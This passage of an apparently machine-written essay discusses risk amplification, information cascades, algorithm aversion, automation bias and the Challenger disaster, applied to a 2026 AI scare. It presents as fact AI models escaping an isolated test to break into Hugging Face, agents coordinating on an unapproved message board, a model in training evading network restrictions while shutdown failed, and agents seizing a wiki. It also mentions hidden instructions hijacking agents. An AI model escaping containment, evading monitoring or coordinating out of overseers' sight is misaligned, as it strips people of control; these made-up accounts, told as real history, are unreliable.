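In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework for such cases called the social amplification of risk. In this framework, scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and neighbours pass on information about an event, each deciding what to repeat, what to leave out and how alarming to make it sound. Their listeners then act on the information by selling their houses, avoiding a product or demanding new laws. These actions cause further harm, which becomes news and can spread to other companies and technologies.

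The same process can make a danger seem smaller. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, kills thousands of Americans a year by causing lung cancer. But it does so invisibly, one household at a time, and there is no company to blame.

The framework describes alarms afterwards better than it predicts them, since it doesn't specify which events people will amplify. The word "amplification" also implies a correct level of concern. Engineers could roughly estimate the harm from Three Mile Island, but there is no such estimate for advanced AI, so anyone who says the press has amplified its risks is also making a claim about how large they are. Even the Three Mile Island accident doesn't explain everything that followed it, because American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s.

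*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, focuses on how people pick up beliefs from one another. When people keep hearing a claim, it comes to mind easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it. Some repeat it because they take other people's belief as evidence, and others because they fear looking callous or foolish if they disagree. Kuran and Sunstein call campaigners who try to set off such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs".

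A simple model shows how copying can mislead a crowd of sensible people. Suppose a warning is as likely to be sound as not, and people judge it one after another. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. If the first two people call the warning sound, the third should agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree on the strength of two people's evidence. Given that the first two agreed, the chance that both were wrong is

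0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. If the thousand people had judged independently, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of people repeating a warning is therefore poor evidence of whether it is true.

### Road deaths after September 11

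After hijackers crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the next 12 months with the average for the previous five years. In 2006 he estimated that about 1,500 people had died on the road because they avoided flying, about six times the number of passengers on the four flights.

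Other researchers disagree about the number and the cause. Garrick Blalock and colleagues accounted for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and estimated in 2009 that the attacks may have led to as many as 2,300 driving deaths. The same year, Jenny Su and colleagues reported no reliable increase in driving or road deaths nationwide. They did find more road deaths and more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people near the attacks drive worse.

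Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for individual states. Road deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, which tended to be in states with plenty of highways and cars. Closeness to New York mattered less. This supports Gigerenzer's explanation, but not any exact total of extra deaths. About 42,000 Americans died on the roads each year, so a 2 percent error in estimating how many would have died anyway changes the estimate of extra deaths by more than 800.

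Avoiding a frightening danger can thus expose people to a familiar one. If a scare about AI led the hospital to switch off its dosing program, patients would be exposed to doctors' prescribing errors instead.

### Why panic is rare

Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s and have rarely found panic, which they define as frantic flight in which people forget their ordinary ties and push others aside. About 17,400 people were in the World Trade Center towers when the planes struck, and US government investigators found that about 99 percent of those below the damaged floors got out. John Drury and colleagues interviewed survivors of the 2005 London bombings, who described strangers often helping each other and little selfishness.

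People can overreact without panicking. During the Three Mile Island accident, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but more than 100,000 left. They had heard conflicting reports about an invisible danger, and driving to a relative's house for a few days was a fairly easy precaution.

This research relies heavily on survivors' accounts and mostly concerns fires, bombs and floods, so it is less informative about a slow danger that nobody can see. Crowds can also do damage without losing self-control. If depositors expect others to empty a bank, each has a good reason to withdraw money first, and the bank may fail.

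Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that officials who fear a public panic can do harm by withholding information that people need.

The public reaction closest to mass flight in 2026 was a rise in internet searches. Searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose more than 5,000 percent from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. Searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools rose more than 500 percent. The article gave no starting numbers, so a 5,000 percent rise could mean an increase from 20 searches to 1,020. Searching for information is also a calm response to worrying news.

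### What would make a warning effective

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an alarming event, short of catastrophe, that might move society to act. In August 2026, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed eight criteria for an effective warning shot. MIRI, an American non-profit, wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, and its researchers judge warning shots by whether they would help bring about effective restraints.

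The event has to be likely, and early enough to leave time for a response. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected, so that people notice it and reconsider what they believe. They must attribute it to AI, and it must produce a backlash against further development rather than enthusiasm for more AI. Somebody must also have a suitable policy ready.

The MIRI researchers doubted that the most commonly discussed events would meet all of these conditions. For example, investigators might never establish that someone had used AI to engineer a virus, and the public might then demand more AI to develop vaccines. The researchers concluded that an effective warning shot may never come and that governments shouldn't wait for one.

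Nobody has tested these criteria against a large set of past alarms, and the backlash criterion depends on MIRI's preferred policy. Someone who wants safer AI rather than a halt could count an event as a success if it led companies to contain their systems better, even if the public remained enthusiastic about AI.

The table applies the criteria to two events from 2026. The ratings are rough judgements, not MIRI's.

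| Criterion | Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Jacob Coxon's resignation, September |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It happened | It happened |
| Timely | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visceral | Weak: limited damage | Strong words, but no visible harm |
| Sudden | Partly: details emerged over weeks | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Partly: others had given similar warnings |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Partly: a warning about AI, not an act by AI |
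| Backlash | Some | More, but with strong opposition |
| Policy ready | Several bills | Several proposals, but the House was in recess |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI said days later its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described agents coordinating over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. One of these investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

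Specialists found the incident alarming, but Engagious' focus groups suggested that much of the public missed it. Nobody lost power or a noticeable amount of money, and few people outside the software industry use Hugging Face.

Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

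An alarm can get a lot of attention without being very informative. The resignation got far more attention than the break-in, but it mostly showed what some insiders believed, whereas the break-in gave people new evidence about what AI systems do.

### Why one resignation spread

X recorded more than 170 million views of Coxon's post. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it, and one person can account for several views.

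The beginning looked like the small-scale work of availability entrepreneurs. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026) reports that Coxon had revised the post several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it. Coxon said he had hoped it would go "a bit viral". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, shared it with 50,000 followers within ten minutes.

Much of what followed fits the idea of a cascade. According to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a pastor in Miami was asked several questions about AI at a Bible study that week, and one of his worship leaders told him that this time felt different because the subject was everywhere in the press. The worship leader was treating the amount of coverage as evidence of danger. A counsellor in Detroit who sent friends a clip of Coxon's television interview found that some agreed, while others thought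 she was "the weird friend". Social pressure could still discourage people from passing on the warning.

But a cascade doesn't explain why this post spread and Sharma's didn't. Coxon thought people were more willing to listen because they had seen the summer's cyberattacks. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* also pointed to months of news about companies struggling to control their agents, and to existing anger about data centres. The film-maker Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk in March and was disappointed by its impact, but in September friends and relatives began calling him about the subject.

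Other differences could matter just as much. Coxon's post was blunter than Sharma's, which also mentioned dangers besides AI. Hubinger's support also made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. Early luck may have played a part too. One success and a few quieter predecessors are too few cases to show how much each of these mattered.

### Opinion before and after

Public attention rose far more than public opinion changed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on September 20, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is almost four points, so the rise could be due to chance. Yet 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were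 calling for a slowdown.

Many people were already alarmed about AI, which left less room for change. In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a later Politico poll, described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The questions differed, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the September warnings.

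The political divide has changed more clearly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. An alarm may therefore affect people differently depending on which politicians they trust. But the figures are three years apart, and the gap may have opened well before Coxon resigned.

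Concern after an alarm can also fade. In the month after the September 11 attacks, 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem, compared with less than 1 percent in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). The figures are 25 years apart, so they don't show how quickly concern faded, but governments had acted long before it fell that low.

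### Separating one alarm from everything else

Comparing polls from before and after an event gives only the total change, which has several parts:

observed change = effect of the event + existing trend + effects of other events + sampling error

The other events in summer and autumn 2026 were unusually large. Two days after Hugging Face's announcement, protesters held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states, which they must have planned before the attack became public. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI research. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. Three days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with him.

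Meanwhile, Americans were choosing a new Congress during a conflict with Iran that was raising fuel prices. Pew Research Center found that the share who were very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose 14 points between July and early October. A person's growing pessimism about AI could be part of a generally worse mood.

People also choose which alarms to study based on what followed them. Anyone who studies only Coxon's post will conclude that a resignation can transform a national debate, and will miss the earlier resignations, which suggest that it usually doesn't.

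Pollsters could do better if they happened to be running a survey when the news broke. Comparing people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after would leave little time for other events to interfere. In this case, pollsters would still have had trouble separating the effect of Coxon's post from that of the statements by colleagues that quickly followed it. They would have measured the effect of the whole episode, and only for a day or two.

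### What governments did

Around the time of the break-in, members of both American parties introduced bills on dangerous AI. One would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and another would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

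President Trump responded by calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, so Understanding AI thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year.

On September 29, less than three weeks after Coxon's post, six AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The September alarm may have hastened this agreement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The American and Chinese governments also began talks on AI that autumn, which they had reportedly been planning since the summer.

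Older cases suggest that an alarm often helps whoever already has a plan. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online companion to the book Soares co-wrote, cites the US invasion of Iraq after September 11, although the attackers had been based mainly in Afghanistan. Some American officials had wanted to remove Iraq's government before the attacks. The article also points out that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have started it.

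The article also predicted that further escape attempts by AI systems would hardly be news. The reaction to the break-in in the summer of 2026 counts against that prediction, since it included bills, an outside investigation and wide coverage. But the article's broader argument, that a frightening event needn't lead to effective action, remains plausible while the main American response is voluntary promises.

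Some people who worry about extinction think governments can be persuaded to act before a disaster. They argue that politicians would die too, so politicians have a personal reason to prevent a catastrophe once they understand the danger. In this view, the priority is explaining the risk. The reactions to Coxon give this some support, since a post alone got senators talking, but talking about a danger is much easier for them than restricting a valuable industry.

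### Votes, use and violence

On November 3, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These votes are stronger evidence of public opposition than a poll, because they had consequences. But opposition was probably higher than average in places where residents had put a measure on the ballot.

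The votes are also weak evidence that people were acting on a fear of extinction. Opponents objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Several pollsters had found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March, months before the break-in and Coxon's resignation. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

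At the same time, people kept using AI. Alphabet said in late October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. That increase covers the whole year, so it might not show a slowdown in growth after September.

Continuing to use a chatbot is poor evidence of whether someone believes AI might kill them, because refusing to use it would hardly change their risk. SmarterArticles describes someone reading the extinction warning and then, within the hour, asking a chatbot to summarise a document. An American who stopped flying after September 11 could at least expect to avoid dying in a hijacking, but someone who stops using ChatGPT is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as everyone else. Voting for restrictions or joining a campaign is a more fitting response to the fear, because only collective action could reduce the danger much.

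A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and somebody later threatened OpenAI's headquarters, according to The News International's *New research reveals rising levels of AI anxiety across the US*. The attack came before the July break-in and the September warnings, so neither could have caused it. Nor is the attack evidence of what the public feels, because one person can be dangerous even if almost nobody shares his views. Caroline Orr Bueno, a behavioural scientist quoted in the same article, thought most people who dislike AI are much more concerned about their pay and utility bills than about a machine takeover.

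### Blaming AI for the November outages

Between November 11 and 17, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The failures drew attention to AI, but the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

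After the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning, an AI attack was an easy explanation to think of. Five failures in a week also look like too many for coincidence. But suppose, for illustration, that failures of this size happen independently and average one a week. The chance of five or more in any particular week is only about 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is

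1 − 0.9963⁵² ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. People notice the bad week and forget the 51 ordinary ones. Failures that share suppliers or software are not independent, which makes clusters more common, again without any attack.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organisations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work.

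The MIRI researchers noted that a warning shot works if people blame AI, whether or not AI was responsible. That may describe politics correctly, but it would be bad advice for a campaigner. Someone who called the November outages an AI attack might win support for a week, then lose it when engineers explained what had happened. An official could instead have said on the first day that nobody had found a link to AI, that investigators were checking, and when they expected to know more.

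## How organisations over-trust, reject and get used to AI

Nurses, analysts and engineers decide every day how far to rely on AI. In the hypothetical hospital, the nurses approve the dosing program's recommendations without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. Another hospital might scrap the same program after one bad dose, even if its doctors make more errors than the program does. This preference for human judgment over a more accurate algorithm is called algorithm aversion. A hospital could also investigate the bad dose, decide that it was tolerable and gradually stop seeing such doses as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

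### Abandoning a better algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In the first, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. One group made 15 predictions and learned how accurate they were, a second watched a statistical model make 15, a third compared the model's predictions with their own, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

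The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they made predictions about business students, and 90 to 97 percent larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's predictions and the human ones, 610 had seen the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than those who hadn't watched it, although in one of the four experiments that tested this, the difference could have been due to chance.

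In the first experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had watched it make predictions rated it at 2.49. Seeing a person make larger errors than the model reliably lowered confidence in the person in only one of four experiments. Losing some confidence in a model after learning that it is imperfect is reasonable, but these participants held the model to a stricter standard than they held themselves.

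Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though these choices were tested in separate experiments. Aversion may therefore be strongest among staff whose own judgment the algorithm would replace.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Many writers cite these experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that participants who had not seen the model err chose it more often than they chose a person. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half thought it came from an algorithm and half from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

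(final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then settled on 153 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and those researchers expected the opposite.

The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living used the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. So experienced staff in an organisation may ignore a good system that new staff readily follow.

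Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile such findings in a 2025 meta-analysis, which pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. They proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. This would explain why people readily consult AI about share prices but want a doctor to consider their own case.

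*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), another meta-analysis, found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations across 76,142 people. It concludes that resistance depends on the context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular hospital's staff will react to a particular program. People's views of what AI can do also change as systems improve, so an experiment with a simple statistical model may understate how much people would trust a current AI system.

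### A little control goes a long way

Managers can make staff much more willing to use an algorithm by letting them change its output slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 288 people predicted high school students' scores on a mathematics test. They were told that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to use the model exactly as it was or not at all, 32 percent chose to use it. That rose to 76 percent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could overrule half the predictions.

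People who could adjust every prediction changed them by an average of only 4.7 percentiles. Both groups with some control over the predictions were more accurate than the group with none. In a later experiment, how much people were allowed to change the predictions hardly affected how many used the model.

The hospital could apply this by letting pharmacists alter each recommended dose by up to 5 percent. But a sense of control might make them just as willing to use a bad program, and a 5 percent change would not correct a tenfold overdose. The method is useful only if someone has already checked that the program outperforms the staff.

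### Accepting wrong answers

When an AI system is wrong, professionals can do worse with it than without it. In 2023, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The first time, they had no AI. In the other three sessions, they saw what they believed were an AI system's findings. The researchers had made these findings wrong in 12 cases. The table shows the radiologists' error rates in cases like these.

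| What the radiologists saw | Missed a patient who needed a scan | Sent a patient for a needless scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI finding, which would stay on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI finding, which would not stay on file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI finding on file, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Outlining the suspicious area reduced missed cases, but only four of the 12 wrong findings were missed cases, so the figures in the first column depend on very few readings. Keeping the AI's finding off the record slightly reduced needless scans, possibly because doctors find it harder to disagree with the AI when a lawyer could later read what it recommended.

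Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. In another 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20 percent of the time and very experienced ones 46 percent. The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell how many of those errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

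Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested both good and bad advice on 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written case histories and X-rays. Without AI they were right 73 percent of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a share *f* of cases received the biased advice, the gains and losses would cancel out when

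2.9 × (1 − *f*) = 11.3 × *f*

which gives an *f* of about 0.2. On these figures, AI would help on average as long as fewer than one case in five received such bad advice. A hospital that knows only that its staff sometimes follow wrong advice can't tell whether it should remove the system.

Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not clearly reduce the damage. Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received only sound advice scored about 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73 percent.

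Making people think before they see the answer seems more promising. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people followed wrong AI advice less often if they had to commit to their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. However, the 199 participants were laypeople judging meals, and they liked the most helpful designs least. Making a system seem less human probably won't help much, because design had little effect on average trust in the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues.

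Checking also takes time. If one dose in 2,000 is seriously harmful and each check takes four minutes, a nurse needs about 133 hours of checking, on average, to find one. A nurse who skips the check to help a patient in pain isn't necessarily irrational. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because errors become rarer and people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. A hospital that relies on its nurses as the last safeguard would do better to have software select the riskiest doses for them to check.

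### How the Challenger launch became acceptable

Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite years of evidence that its rocket joints were faulty. Each joint had two rubber rings to keep hot gas from escaping, and was designed on the assumption that the gas would not damage them.

In November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight. They investigated, concluded that the ring still had a wide safety margin and let flights continue. When erosion returned in 1984, they treated it as expected, within limits, because they had tests and a record of successful flights to show that it was tolerable.

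After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that gas had got past a first ring, and they relied on the second ring as a backup. A few months later they found damage to a backup ring too. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but its managers waived it before each flight.

The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

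Vaughan argued in a 1996 book that the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives or broken NASA's rules. The rules let them accept a risk if they documented their reasons, and each acceptance became a precedent for the next one. The final decision, which looked reckless to outsiders, was to the managers a small step beyond what they had accepted before.

A run of successes can make such a step seem safer than it is. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38 percent (0.96²⁴).

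The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in 2025. He argued that companies know hidden instructions in a web page or email can hijack an AI agent, but give agents more access because nothing terrible has happened yet. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar point about developers who let coding agents run commands without asking permission, and predicted that the habit would lead to a disaster like *Challenger*. The mechanism they describe is plausible, but neither measured how often tolerating known weaknesses leads to serious harm.

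### Cases chosen after a disaster

The same objection applies to Vaughan. Researchers look for tolerated faults after a disaster, but few look for them in organisations that had no disaster. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 risky projects tolerate a recurring fault, and that ten of the 1,000 end in disaster, nine of them among the 600. Someone who studies only the disasters will find tolerated faults in 90 percent of them. But 591 of the 990 projects that avoided disaster, or 60 percent, tolerated faults too. In this example, tolerating a fault would multiply the risk of disaster by six, from 0.25 to 1.5 percent, but would still be a poor way to predict which project will fail.

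Engineers also have to tolerate some anomalies, because no machine would ever fly if everything had to work perfectly first. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after falling foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and investigators drew on Vaughan's work to explain why NASA had come to accept it. This is useful support for Vaughan's theory because she developed it before the accident, but investigators again looked for the pattern after people had died.

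### Optimism, incentives and silence

Leaders may accept more risk than their staff because they expect things to go well. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers may have needed to believe in a low figure to defend the programme, so we can't tell whether their estimate came from optimism or incentives.

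AI companies have strong reasons to move quickly. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer told staff the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. A year earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that a spokesperson called this description unfair and said the company's safety practices were rigorous. Shorter testing is evidence of pressure, but automation can make tests faster without making them worse.

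Staff often keep quiet about problems. In a 2003 study by Frances Milliken and colleagues, 34 of 40 employees from various industries said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, according to Fortune (2024). At the time, departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI risked losing their shares in the company. OpenAI dropped that condition after reporters revealed it.

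Leaders can hear a warning clearly and still overrule it. In the *Challenger* case, Thiokol's engineers did object, so silence was not the main problem. Silence also describes the AI industry poorly in 2026, when more than a thousand employees signed a public letter about pacing AI research.

### OpenAI's pause and its critic

OpenAI paused model testing for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Shepparton News reported in August. On September 20, a model in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on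 October 1, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

Two days later, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after leading the writing of safety reports for 12 major releases. Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson's description of a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

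OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. It also said it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators.

Some of the record resembles Vaughan's account. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and officials who knew about it chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. NASA's engineers similarly found new erosion less alarming because they had seen erosion before. But the decision not to disclose the episode doesn't show that staff had stopped worrying.

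OpenAI's response to an earlier problem fits better. In July, it described how a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its tests had missed. Staff paused access, added tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The repairs may well have worked. But if the company counts both smooth and failed releases in the method's favour, it is likely to question the method only after a disaster.

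OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader over the summer, and its head of safety systems left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The *Challenger* commission had criticised NASA for having some safety staff report to the people whose work they checked. OpenAI's merger could create a similar conflict, but it could also give safety staff earlier influence over research, so the new structure alone is little evidence of whether oversight has weakened.

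The September breach is less clearly a case of normalised deviance. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had reduced its models' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. Its own tests later found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If staff didn't know about these weaknesses when they kept the connections, they made a security mistake, whereas normalisation would mean that they knew and had stopped caring.

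The strongest evidence against normalisation is that OpenAI's limits became stricter. NASA's engineers accepted more damage after each flight, while OpenAI began training its most advanced models without live internet access. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it could have sold. Its interim head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In September, it also began publishing regular reports of AI misbehaviour and said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

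These measures required sacrifices, so they are more convincing than a statement of good intentions. But they came while reporters, politicians and other companies were watching closely, and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after announcing Astra's delay. An organisation can also get used to a fault while trying to fix it, as NASA and Thiokol did in 1985, when they were working on a better joint but kept flying with the old one.

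A few months is too short a time to show which way OpenAI's standards are moving. It would help to compare the limits the company set before each test with those it applied once it had the results and a release was due. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Outsiders who could read successive versions of these safety cases might notice if a limit had been relaxed. In September, though, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

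## Tests of forecasting and of decision methods for leaders

A company that writes a safety case forecasts what its system will do. Its managers must also forecast how staff, customers and politicians will react if the system goes wrong. Researchers have tested both kinds of forecast, and neither psychologists nor AI experts did especially well.

### Whether psychologists can forecast social change

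*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and predicted their monthly values for the following 12 months. In November, 120 teams forecast the remaining six months using newer data.

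The researchers scored each forecast as

average error of the forecast ÷ average monthly change in the earlier data

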